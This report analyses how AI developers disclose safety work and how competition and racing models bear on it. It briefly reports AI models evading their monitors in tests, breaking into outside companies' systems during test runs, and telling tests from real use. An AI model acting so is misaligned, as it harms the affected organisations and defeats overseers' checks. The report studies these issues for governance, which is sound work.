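# Safety disclosure and competition between AI developers when compliance is hard to verify

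## Why outsiders cannot tell whether an AI developer follows its safety rules

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. These companies say that they test their models for dangerous abilities, put safeguards around them and hold a model back when the safeguards fall short. Safety compliance means doing this work, whether a law, an industry standard or the company's own policy requires it. The work takes time and money, and customers, investors, regulators and rivals see very little of it. A careless developer can therefore skip some of the work, pass for a careful one and keep the savings. Safety disclosure means publishing information about tests, safeguards and failures so that outsiders can tell careful developers from careless ones. How well this works depends on how much of the information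 outsiders can check.

### What the work is and what it costs

Developers test new models for dangerous capabilities, especially the ability to help someone build a biological weapon, carry out cyberattacks or automate AI research. They put safeguards on the product, such as filters that block dangerous requests and limits on who gets access. They monitor what their models do, both when customers use them and when the company uses them internally. They also guard the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a thief who copies the weights can run the model without the filters. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of twelve developers' policies by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that all twelve include safeguards at release and eleven include weight security. Only nine set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and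 eight name conditions under which the company would stop developing a model.

Among the burdens of safety measures, extra computing has the clearest figures. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) found that filters against misuse added 23.7% to the computing needed to run a model. Its successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), reported a version with 3.5% of the previous generation's overhead that refused about one ordinary query in 2,000. Filtering therefore now takes fairly little computing, but monitoring still takes a lot. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts monitoring overhead at roughly 20% of the computing that the monitored work uses. An earlier OpenAI post, *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, reported that safety checks took up to 16% of total computing in some launches, but the two percentages have different bases.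 The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI has not disclosed what share of its total computing it monitors, so outsiders cannot calculate the total overhead.

Safety measures may hurt a developer most by delaying its work. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI stopped one stage of training on its newest models for two weeks, put its largest planned training run on hold, and wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research". In November Anthropic delayed the start of training its next model by at least six weeks. Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security projects, was moving more than 100 others, and had fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called six weeks substantial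 in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. Before its stock-market listing, the company had warned investors in its prospectus that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and reduce revenue, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*.

The companies reported all of these figures, and they have some reason to make what they give up for safety look large. Still, a developer that devoted less staff and computing to safety could use more of both to build a better model.

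### The documents developers publish

Most of what outsiders know comes from safety frameworks, system cards and risk reports. A safety framework, such as Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), sets out in advance which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it will do when it finds them. A system card accompanies the release of a particular model and covers its tests, risks and safeguards. System cards can be quite frank. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, which summarises the system card, reports that the model could sometimes evade its monitors when testers instructed it to try. A risk report periodically assesses the overall risk from a developer's models, including some that it uses only internally. Anthropic undertakes to publish one every three to six months.

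Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023, two months after leading AI companies made voluntary safety commitments to the White House. Sixteen companies agreed to write frameworks at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. By December 2025, METR counted twelve companies that had published one. Risk reports began as a trial in October 2025, when *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed the danger of Anthropic's models acting against human wishes. Anthropic published the first full edition in February 2026 and a second, 186 pages long, in August. Some jurisdictions now require such documents by law.

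### Promising, doing, disclosing and verifying

A developer can publish a long system card without having kept its framework, because promising, doing, disclosing and verifying the work are separate steps. The developer promises when it writes down what it will do, and its staff then do all or part of the work. The developer discloses when it publishes an account of the work. Verification happens when someone other than the developer checks whether that account is true. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines verification as confirming whether a specific claim, commitment or property is true.

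An invented example shows how a developer can break its safety promises and still report accurately on its testing and filters. A company called Larkfield is about to release a model called Heron. In its safety framework, Larkfield promises that specialists will spend four weeks before every release trying to get help with biological weapons from the model, and that filters will cover all traffic after release. Then a rival brings its own launch forward. The specialists get nine days, on a version of Heron that Larkfield later trains further. The filters cover the public app, but engineers leave them off a separate channel for one large customer. In the system card, Larkfield accurately states that experts tested Heron for biological risk, that the results fell below the company's threshold, and that the public app has filters. An outside laboratory then gets access to the app for a week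 and confirms that the filters stop the attacks the laboratory knows about.

An outsider can read the promise and the disclosure in full. The laboratory's check is also public, but it covers only the app. The outsider cannot see what Larkfield did, because the nine days, the later training and the unfiltered channel are known only inside the company. A rival that spent the full four weeks on its final model and filtered everything could publish an identical system card.

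A developer can also break its safety rules by accident. Anthropic has used filters against biological-weapons requests since May 2025. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that, until April 2026, the filters did not run on any traffic from the platforms where contractors rate and converse with the company's models. About 50,000 people had access and produced some 133 million exchanges. A software setting for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging, so the company did not notice. When it did, it had a model search the old transcripts. Staff read the suspicious ones that did not come from the company's own testing and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic judged it very unlikely that the gap had raised real-world risk, but more likely than before that similar gaps existed elsewhere.

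In February, while the filters were still off for contractors, Anthropic published a risk report that rated the danger "very low" without considering those platforms. It has since corrected the rating to "low". No reader of the February report could have found the error, and the public learned of it in August only because Anthropic chose to disclose it. The Next Web adds that no rival has published anything comparable about its own safeguards. Outsiders cannot tell whether the rivals have no such gap, have not looked for one, or have found one and kept quiet.

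Amodei (2026) concedes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that, even with Anthropic's lengthy reports, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026) singled out this passage in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*. Readers have to trust the company about what it leaves out. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi found the August edition moderately reassuring, presuming that the company was "not silently omitting the worst of it".

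AI developers have good reasons to withhold some information. Anthropic allows itself to redact a risk report to comply with the law, protect trade secrets or privacy, or withhold details that could help someone cause harm. For example, a full description of how a company tests for biological weapons would be useful to people who want to build one. But even when a company has a good reason to withhold evidence, readers are less able to check its conclusions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, an outside assessment of part of the February report, found that Anthropic's argument in that section relied substantially on evidence the public cannot see, such as the company's own test suites. METR could ask Anthropic more than two dozen questions about it, an option ordinary readers did not have.

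### Why using a model does not show whether it is safe

With most products, customers find out about quality by using them. That works for much of what an AI model does: a programmer learns within days whether a model writes good code. It fails for safety, partly because the failures that matter are rare. In July 2026 Anthropic announced that, in a review of past test runs, it had found three cases in which its Claude models had broken into outside organisations' systems. The review covered 141,006 runs, which makes one incident in about 47,000. At that rate someone who watched 1,000 runs would have a 2% chance of seeing even one incident, and would need over 32,000 runs to have an even chance. Now compare a second model that is ten times safer. An observer of 1,000 runs would see a clean record 98% of the time with the first model and 99.8% of the time with the second, so a clean record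 says almost nothing about which is which. (These were evaluation runs, so the rate in everyday use could be very different.)

Outsiders cannot easily confirm even the count of three incidents. In a follow-up letter to Anthropic, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, listed questions that the company had not fully answered. They included which models and what period the 141,006 runs covered, and whether Anthropic could affirm that there had been no other incidents.

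Those break-ins happened in tests, which developers run in private. Outsiders learn of a failure when the developer announces it or a victim notices. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, Google's Gemini broke into three companies during a cybersecurity test in May 2026. Google disclosed this in September, after an inquiry from the *Wall Street Journal*. In July, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face detected the intrusion a week before OpenAI announced that its models were responsible.

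Developers also use some models internally without releasing them to customers. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that in August 2026 Anthropic described an unreleased "Model 2", which its staff use heavily for coding and other work and which it does not plan to sell. The model is somewhat more capable than the strongest one Anthropic had released by then, and it had not gone through the full set of tests that precede a release. Such a model can still do damage, for instance by breaking out of a test or sabotaging the training of its successor. Anthropic's policy requires a risk report to cover an internal model only if the company itself determines that the model could pose significantly greater risks than those already reported.

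### Hidden quality and hidden action

Economists distinguish two ways a seller can know more than a buyer: hidden quality, where the buyer cannot see what the product is like, and hidden action, where nobody outside the firm can see what the firm did. Hidden quality covers whether Heron would help a determined person make a weapon, and hidden action covers whether Larkfield's specialists worked for nine days or four weeks.

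Following a safety framework and releasing a safe model need not go together. Heron may be harmless despite Larkfield's short test, and a careful developer may do everything in its framework and still release a model with a flaw that nobody found. A model's quality is often partly hidden from its developer as well as from outsiders. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that models have increasingly learned to tell a test from real use, so a dangerous capability can go undetected before release even when the developer looks for it in good faith.

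Some safety work, such as weight security or a delay, is almost pure hidden action because it leaves no trace in the product. When Anthropic announced its six-week postponement, a writer at Tech Trenches asked how outsiders would know it had happened, since they had not seen the original date and would not see training begin. The writer still believed that Anthropic had moved something, because the prospectus also mentioned a delay, and false statements in a prospectus carry legal risk.

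More testing of the finished model helps reveal hidden quality, but it would probably never reveal Larkfield's nine days. Someone would have to see the company's records and question its staff to discover those. Brundage and colleagues note that most outside assessments still rely on public information and publicly available products.

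## How a developer that skips safety measures gains on a careful one

Customers who cannot tell Larkfield's nine days of testing from its rival's four weeks will pay both companies the same price. The standard account of such markets comes from Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, which takes second-hand cars as its example. ("Lemon" is American slang for a bad car.)

### The lemons argument

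The owner of a used car knows whether it is good. A buyer knows only roughly what share of the cars on sale are good, so good and bad cars sell at the same price, which reflects their average quality. That price is too low for someone with a good car, who tends to keep it. The average quality of the cars on sale then falls, buyers offer less, and the owners of the next-best cars keep theirs too.

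In Akerlof's numerical example, nobody trades even though every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner. The quality of the cars ranges evenly from 0 to 2. Owners value a car at its quality, and buyers value it at one and a half times its quality. At a price of 1, only owners of cars with quality up to 1 will sell. Those cars average 0.5, so buyers value them at 0.75. At a price of 0.75, the average drops to 0.375, which buyers value at 0.56. At every price, buyers value the cars on offer at less than the price.

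Akerlof wrote that "the returns for good quality accrue mainly to the entire group". Someone who brings a good car to market raises the average quality slightly, and all the sellers share the benefit. Most of the cost of a lemon likewise falls on the other sellers. Dishonesty therefore costs more than what cheated buyers lose, because it also drives away honest business.

Unlike car owners, AI developers can choose the quality of what they sell. A careful developer that earns too little can stop being careful instead of leaving the market. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, treat AI risk as a market failure and argue that uncertainty about that risk keeps many large companies from adopting AI. If so, some customers would probably pay extra for a model they knew to be safe.

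### What the careless developer earns

Suppose that buyers value an AI model at v = 100 for what it can do, and would pay p = 12 more if they knew that its developer was careful. They do not know, and they put the chance that any given developer is careful at q. They therefore pay every developer v + qp. Each developer spends 80 to produce and run the model, and a careful one spends another k = 5 on safety work. (All of these numbers are invented.)

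With q = 0.5, the price is 106. The careful developer earns 106 − 80 − 5 = 21, and the careless one earns 106 − 80 = 26. The difference is always k, because q changes the price by the same amount for both.

If every developer is careful and buyers believe it, the price is 112 and each developer earns 27. Any one of them could then earn 32 by skipping safety measures. As more developers skip them and buyers realize it, q and the price both fall. When nobody is careful, the price is 100 and each developer earns 20 instead of 27. Even then, a developer that resumed the safety measures would earn only 15, because buyers would not know it had.

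The fewer developers an industry has, the more each one loses by lowering the industry's average. If one of n developers starts skipping the safety work and buyers adjust q correctly, the price falls by p/n. With three developers it falls by 4, which offsets most of the 5 saved. With two it falls by 6, which is more than the developer saves. But this assumes that buyers track the industry's average accurately while knowing nothing about individual developers. They probably learn about a change in the average only after something has gone wrong.

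### Detection and verified disclosure

A developer might also get caught. Let d be the chance that someone discovers the skipped work, and L what the developer then loses in fines, damages or business. Skipping saves k and costs dL on average, so a developer that cares only about profit does the work if

dL > k.

If the chance of discovery, d, is one in ten, L must exceed 50. If it is one in a hundred, L must exceed 500, about 19 times what the careless developer earns on a sale. Outsiders rarely see a failure and almost never see how long a company tested, so d may well be closer to one in a hundred.

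Alternatively, a careful developer can pay someone to confirm that it did the work. Call the cost of this a, and set it at 2. Buyers now know that the developer is careful and pay the full 112, so it earns 112 − 80 − 5 − 2 = 25. If they also conclude that any developer without such confirmation is careless, they pay the others only 100, and the careless developer earns 20. Verified disclosure therefore reverses the advantage when

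p > k + a,

which in this case is 12 > 7.

The second half of that argument depends on how buyers interpret silence. Just after one developer gets verified, buyers may still think that half of the others are careful and pay them 106. The verified developer now earns 25 instead of 21, but a careless one still earns 26 and has no reason to change. The verified developer earns more than a careless one only when buyers put the chance that an unverified developer is careful below about 42%. Their estimate may fall that far through unravelling, in which the best firms disclose first and buyers then think worse of those that stay silent, but this does not always happen.

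| Situation | Careful developer earns | Careless developer earns |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers cannot tell, q = 1 | 27 | 32 |
| Buyers cannot tell, q = 0.5 | 21 | 26 |
| Buyers cannot tell, q = 0 | 15 | 20 |
| q = 0.5, with detection (d = 0.1, L = 60) | 21 | 20 |
| Verified disclosure, silence counts as careless | 25 | 20 |

The extra price p also has to be high enough, and customers have little reason to pay for preventing harm to other people. If p were 6, the verified developer would earn 19 and the careless one 20. A modest risk of detection could then make the verified developer the more profitable one, because its effect adds to that of the extra price. Once customers take silence as a sign of carelessness, being careful and verified pays if p + dL > k + a.

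The cost of verification depends partly on who sells it. *The Market for Lemons and the Regulator's Signalling Problem* (Long, 2023) adds an inspector to the car market who sells certificates of quality. If quality ranges from 0 to 1 and the fee is 0.1, sellers with quality below 0.2 do not buy a certificate. An inspector who maximises profit charges 0.25, and half of the sellers do not buy one. The inspector can earn more by making some results random, because weak sellers then buy certificates hoping for a flattering result. An evaluator that depends on developers' fees might have the same incentive.

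### Racing to the precipice

So far k has been money, but safety work also takes time. A developer that finishes later may lose customers or technical leadership to a rival. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models an extreme version, in which several teams race to build the first transformative AI and only the winner's system matters.

Each of n teams starts with a random capability c between 0 and a maximum µ, then chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0, a team values a rival's success as much as its own, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

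A team can raise its score by at most 1 by dropping its precautions, so the maximum µ measures how much skill matters compared with skipping safety. At µ = 2, for example, the skill gap between the strongest and weakest possible teams is twice the most a team could gain by dropping its precautions.

The simplest case is one in which no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. Suppose that one of them lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε:

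- Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of a rival is worth se, because the rival's AI would have worked with probability s and left the team e worse off. The expected gain is εse/µ.
- If it wins anyway, which happens with probability 1/n, its AI is now ε more likely to cause a disaster. The expected loss is ε/n.

Teams keep cutting safety until the gain from cutting further equals the loss, which happens at s = µ/(en). If that number is above 1, they stay at full safety. Otherwise, the chance of a disaster is 1 − µ/(en), which rises with the number of teams and the level of enmity. With µ = 1 and e = 1, the chance is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. Halving the enmity between two teams reduces it to zero.

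Now let the teams learn more. A team that knows only its own capability takes more risk the weaker it is, since it needs the extra score more. With two teams and e = 1, it chooses s = c/2. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the winner's safety depends on its lead over the runner-up. The leader chooses the lead divided by e (up to a maximum of 1), which is just safe enough that the runner-up gains nothing by taking more risk to overtake it. A leader with a close rival therefore takes almost no precautions. With µ = 2, the formulas give these chances of a disaster:

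| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Ignorance is the safest condition in each row, and Armstrong and colleagues found that this holds generally. The order of the other two conditions can reverse. With µ = 0.5 and e = 0.5, two teams that know everything have a 67% chance of a disaster, against 78% if each knows only its own capability. When each team knows only its own capability, adding teams can also reduce the danger instead of raising it, because weak teams take the risks and a weak team seldom beats many rivals. At µ = 10 and e = 1, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of a disaster from 1.3% to 0.5%.

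The teams learn about capability, but they never observe how careful a rival is. The result doesn't suggest that Larkfield should hide its nine days of testing. As an argument against disclosure, it applies more to the parts of a system card that show how strong a model is, such as its scores on tests of dangerous capabilities.

### What later models confirm and what they limit

In the 2013 model, the team with the highest score always wins. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) added luck to a race between two states. A decisiveness parameter, m, determines how much a small lead improves the chance of winning. When m is very large, their results match those of the 2013 model. When m is smaller, they still find that states which know nothing about capabilities, even their own, are never in more danger than states which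 each know only their own. But public knowledge becomes safer than private knowledge, because states that discover a wide gap compete less hard, and states that discover a narrow one gain less by skipping safety measures.

In their plotted example, the switch comes at m = 6. At that value, a state whose lead is worth a tenth of what it could gain by dropping all precautions has a 65% chance of winning. Frontier developers with similar models mostly continue to sell alongside each other, so a small lead in an ordinary release is probably much less decisive. A race to automate AI research could be far more decisive if the first company to succeed leaves the rest behind.

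Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the late 1950s. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted of mass production, and the US Air Force, which could not verify this, believed it was far behind. By 1961 the United States had built 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose their historical cases to fit their model's categories, so the cases illustrate the model more than they test it.

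In both of these models, each side chooses its safety level once. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) instead model two firms that can change speed at any time and react to each other. Safety research advances at a fixed pace. When the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If new capabilities stay hidden until deployment, going slowly together is harder to sustain, because a firm that secretly speeds up can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Over a middle range of risk, cooperation survives only if that delay is short enough. Rivals would not normally see the capabilities of an unreleased model such as Anthropic's "Model 2".

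This considerably limits the 2013 result. Knowing a rival's strength is dangerous if a team can use it only to decide how much risk to take, but it also lets companies notice and respond to a broken promise. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models an even more open arrangement, in which every lab publishes its capability findings immediately. In the model, no lab can then get ahead, and all of them slow to the pace they would choose jointly. Gan adds that real releases come late, leave some research private, and help foreign rivals.

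The newer models come closer to the 2013 paper's findings on the number of competitors. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed and a catastrophe becomes more likely. Gan likewise finds that each additional lab gives the others more reason to race.

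The two models differ on how much one careful developer can achieve alone. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the university's own account of the research, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that rivals should slow down when one company can convincingly commit to safety. In Gan's model, rivals slow down only partly, so one lab's restraint achieves much less than a rule for all. The size of the difference depends on assumptions about the prize, but both models require rivals to know that the slowdown is real.

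Gan also uses an illustrative scenario to show how much time labs could save by racing. Three racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of a catastrophe. Under a common rule, they would take 69 months, with a 4.1% chance. The 18 months and the 75% are inputs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and nobody has measured either.

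If every lab had to devote 25% of its computing to safety, instead of the 5% in the baseline, but still gained as much from arriving early, the risk would fall only to 53.6%. In terms of the smaller model, buyers who pay p for verified safety can cover the money a developer spent on it, but they may not make up for the weeks the developer lost.

Competition can also make developers wait. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that either release now or test privately and release later. Releasing first wins a larger market share, but it also shows the rival whether the technology is safe, especially if both products work in similar ways. When the risk that the technology is unsafe is fairly low, both firms may release too early. When the risk is higher, each may wait to learn from the other's release, even though they would earn more jointly if both released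 early. When it is high enough, neither releases early, with or without competition.

### When the advantage disappears

Repeat customers can punish a developer by no longer buying from it. Akerlof observed that a brand name gives buyers "a means of retaliation" in this way. Suppose the careful developer, which earns 21 per sale, expects to make 20 more sales to the same customer. If the customer would leave on discovering skipped safety work, the loss L is 420, and skipping the work once to save 5 loses money on average when the chance of discovery d exceeds 1.2%.

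But the customer may stay, because a model with poor safeguards can still write excellent code and, as Choi and colleagues note, personalised AI agents make it costly to switch. Suppose the customer stays but stops paying for safety. The developer then charges 100, gives up the safety work for good, and earns 20 per sale instead of 21. L is now 20, so d must exceed 25%. A developer loses more from a damaged reputation when buyers trusted the industry in the first place. At q = 1, its earnings per sale would drop from 27 to 20, and a 3.6% chance of discovery would be enough.

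Guarantees, by contrast, make the seller pay directly for a bad product. Tomei and colleagues report that some AI providers offer customers unlimited indemnities, which are promises to cover their losses. Legal liability can also make developers compensate people who never bought the product. Either one deters a developer from skipping safety work only if skipping it is expected to add more than k to these payments. For that to happen, someone has to trace the harm to the developer. A company also cannot pay out more than it owns, so liability deters least where the possible damage is greatest.

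According to Choi and colleagues, a liability rule that would lead a single firm to choose the socially best release date may not stop two competing firms from releasing too early, because waiting would give the rival the larger market share. A single firm chooses the best date when the ratio of the harm it does not pay for to the harm it does pay for equals the ratio of its customers' benefit to its profit. For example, if customers gain 30 and the firm earns 10, the firm should bear a quarter of any damage because it receives a quarter of the total benefit.

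A developer also has some reason to be careful because an accident would ruin it too, but that reason is too weak. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a disaster leaves every team with nothing, including the winner, yet two well-informed teams still run a 42% risk of one. Gan explains that each lab counts the damage its speed could do to its own future but ignores the damage to its rivals' futures. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that with enough firms in the market, each keeps racing even when it expects reaching the goal to leave it worse off, because it would suffer from a rival's catastrophe anyway and may as well try to win.

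Fudenberg and Koh are more hopeful when the danger is large. When the risk is low, both firms race. When it is high enough, racing flat out is no longer stable, because a firm would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival never did. In between, either racing or slowing down together can last, as in an assurance game, because exposure to an accident gives the firms a reason to slow down together but not alone. In one example from this middle range, two equal firms each earn 0.40 by slowing down together and about 0.34 by racing. A firm with a small lead that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns 0.3396, slightly less than the 0.3448 it would get by racing.

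People may respond to such a risk less than these calculations imply. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe choices earned more immediately but raised the player's own risk of a setback after winning or tying, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. Participants chose the unsafe option about as often when the maximum was 90% as when it was 60%.

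In a further, unplanned analysis of 338 participants, players were more likely to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had just done so. There was weaker evidence that falling behind had the same effect. A short game is weak evidence of how the boards of AI companies behave, but if companies react to each other in the same way, raising L may change their behaviour less than the condition dL > k suggests. Each developer's beliefs about what its rivals are doing would then matter more.

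## What AI companies have done under competitive pressure

Several frontier developers have made their safety rules depend on what their rivals do. The clearest example is OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was rewriting the framework as of August 2026.

### Clauses about rivals' releases

Under OpenAI's framework, if another company releases a model with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards" that it requires against the same kind of danger. It must first rigorously confirm the release and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other company's, and share evidence that they are. Fortune (2025) reported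 criticism of the clause when OpenAI published it.

The argument for such a clause rests on marginal risk, the danger a model adds to that of the models already available. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a rival's filters stop 40% of attempts to get help with a biological weapon, while OpenAI's stop 90%. If OpenAI weakened its filters to 60%, a determined attacker would gain little, because the rival's model would still be easier to misuse. But other developers would then only have to be safer than the most careless one. The argument also works only for misuse. When models break into other companies' systems during tests, as OpenAI's and Anthropic's have done, each careless developer adds more accidents.

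OpenAI would also have to find out how good the rival's safeguards are. If a rival had strong safeguards but published nothing about them, it could look careless, and OpenAI might lower its own safeguards in response. The requirement of rigorous confirmation should prevent this only if OpenAI can learn more about a rival than the public can.

OpenAI can also take rivals into account less visibly. Its Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, considers "the baseline risk from other deployments" whenever it decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI commits to publishing its reasoning for major releases, but its conditions for relaxing safeguards do not apply to this decision.

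Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the ordinary decision to release a model that could help people do harm includes considering what other public models can do and how well their developers protect them. If those models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, Google says "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low". Google does not promise in this passage to announce the comparison or to stay ahead of the rival.

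Google considers other developers' security when it decides how well to guard any model's weights against theft. Its framework lets it accept the level they apply to similar models, so if the whole industry guards its weights poorly, Google could do the same and still follow the framework. Google does not list rivals' safeguards among its considerations for releasing models that could automate AI research, where part of the danger is that the model itself acts against human wishes.

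Under its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, Meta compares each new model with a "reference class" of similar models, including other companies', to anticipate risks and see which safeguards might suit it. Meta has also changed how it defines a dangerous model. In the previous version, which METR quotes, Meta assessed how far a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic plan. Read literally, that standard excluded any model whose help was already available from a rival's model. Meta now assesses whether a model would "substantially contribute" to the plan, which a model can do even if a rival's already offers the same help.

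That change makes the rule stricter, but another makes it vaguer. Meta used to write that it would "stop development" if it could not reduce a model's critical risk. In the corresponding sentence, it now mentions only a set of measures, although it still says it would develop a dangerous model only with working safeguards. Competition alone is unlikely to explain a revision that makes the rule stricter in one way and vaguer in another.

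These clauses show that companies expect competition to make their rules harder to follow. They are much weaker evidence that any company has relaxed a safeguard, since a company that planned to relax one quietly would have little reason to publish the conditions for doing it.

### Anthropic's pause commitment

According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed in its first Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. This commitment did not depend on what rivals did. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced it with a less firm policy that separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

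Anthropic's safety recommendations for AI developers can differ widely from its own commitments. One threshold concerns AI that could replace the few experts capable of designing new biological weapons. Anthropic recommends that a developer of such a model show that even well-funded attackers would be unlikely to get past its filters reliably or steal its weights. The company itself promises protections at least as strong as its existing ones, applied to more kinds of use.

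Anthropic's explanation for the change closely resembles the racing models. It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and responsible developers could no longer do safety research. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reports that Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments did not make sense with competitors "blazing ahead". Anthropic adds that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for, so it gave up the commitment in anticipation.

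This is the most direct sign from these companies that competition weakened a safety rule, because the company itself gives competition as the reason. But a developer that found its rule too expensive or too hard to apply might also prefer to blame its rivals. There is some evidence that the rule was hard to apply. Anthropic says that specific lists of controls for future models proved "overly rigid", and it revised its threshold for automated AI research in April and July 2026 because it had trouble defining the threshold.

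Anthropic had also been loosening details of its safety rules well before 2026. In October 2024 it replaced some specific testing rules, such as using 1% of computing to draw out a model's full abilities, with more general ones. In May 2025, the month it introduced its filters against biological-weapons requests, it stopped requiring the corresponding security standard to protect against sophisticated insiders. The company said that few employees could steal a model and that the main danger came from large numbers of users getting past the filters. That may be right, but the change also made the standard easier to meet just when the company needed to meet it.

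People disagree about whether Anthropic broke a promise when it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had abandoned many commitments, including one not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous. According to thezvi, Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the changes, considers the earlier strategy of specific commitments a mistake and prefers aspirational goals. An Anthropic insider points out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, that the policy had always warned that the company might revise key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones, but concedes that readers could easily have thought the policy was binding. If they did, the policy gave them less assurance than they believed.

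In place of the unconditional pause, Anthropic now promises to delay in two situations. Both concern models that could automate AI research:

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay development and release as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise ends if it loses its lead.
- If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

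Suppose that Anthropic and two rivals all have such models. Both rivals are equally careful, but one publishes convincing evidence of it and the other publishes almost nothing. Anthropic then has neither a clear lead nor strong evidence about every competitor, so neither promise applies. The promise that depends on evidence would have applied if the second rival had also shown how careful it was. Anthropic says that it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but it does not commit to it. It admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in, and hopes that developers will invest in "legible demonstrations" of their safety work.

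Anthropic has stricter procedures than Google for arguing that its models add little to an already high risk. If Anthropic relies partly on that argument to go ahead, it must explain in its risk report what it knows about rivals' models and safeguards and how this affected its decision. If the argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, must approve the report. Readers can then see when Anthropic cites competition as a reason for taking a risk, although the company can redact the details.

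### What companies could show for their White House promises

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored the 16 companies that had signed the 2023 commitments, which cover matters such as adversarial testing, the security of model weights and public reporting. They divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. A company scored 1 on an indicator if its own public documents showed that it had done what it promised, and 0 otherwise.

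The 16 companies scored 53% on average, ranging from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI. They did especially badly on the weight security commitment, which was judged on three indicators. The average for that commitment was 17%, and only Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI scored above zero.

These figures measure public evidence of companies' conduct, and the conduct itself could be better or worse than they suggest. Wang and colleagues used only what the companies had published by the end of 2024, excluding leaks and press reports. A company that guards its weights extremely well but keeps its defences secret to avoid helping thieves scores zero. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, obliged companies to publish anything. Some signatories largely do not develop models, so a promise to guard unreleased weights hardly applies to them.

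The commitments were also vague. The White House did not specify what would count as keeping them or who would check, and nobody had to report on whether the companies had done so. Wang and colleagues recommend more precise promises and a public report from each company, for instance six months after it signs.

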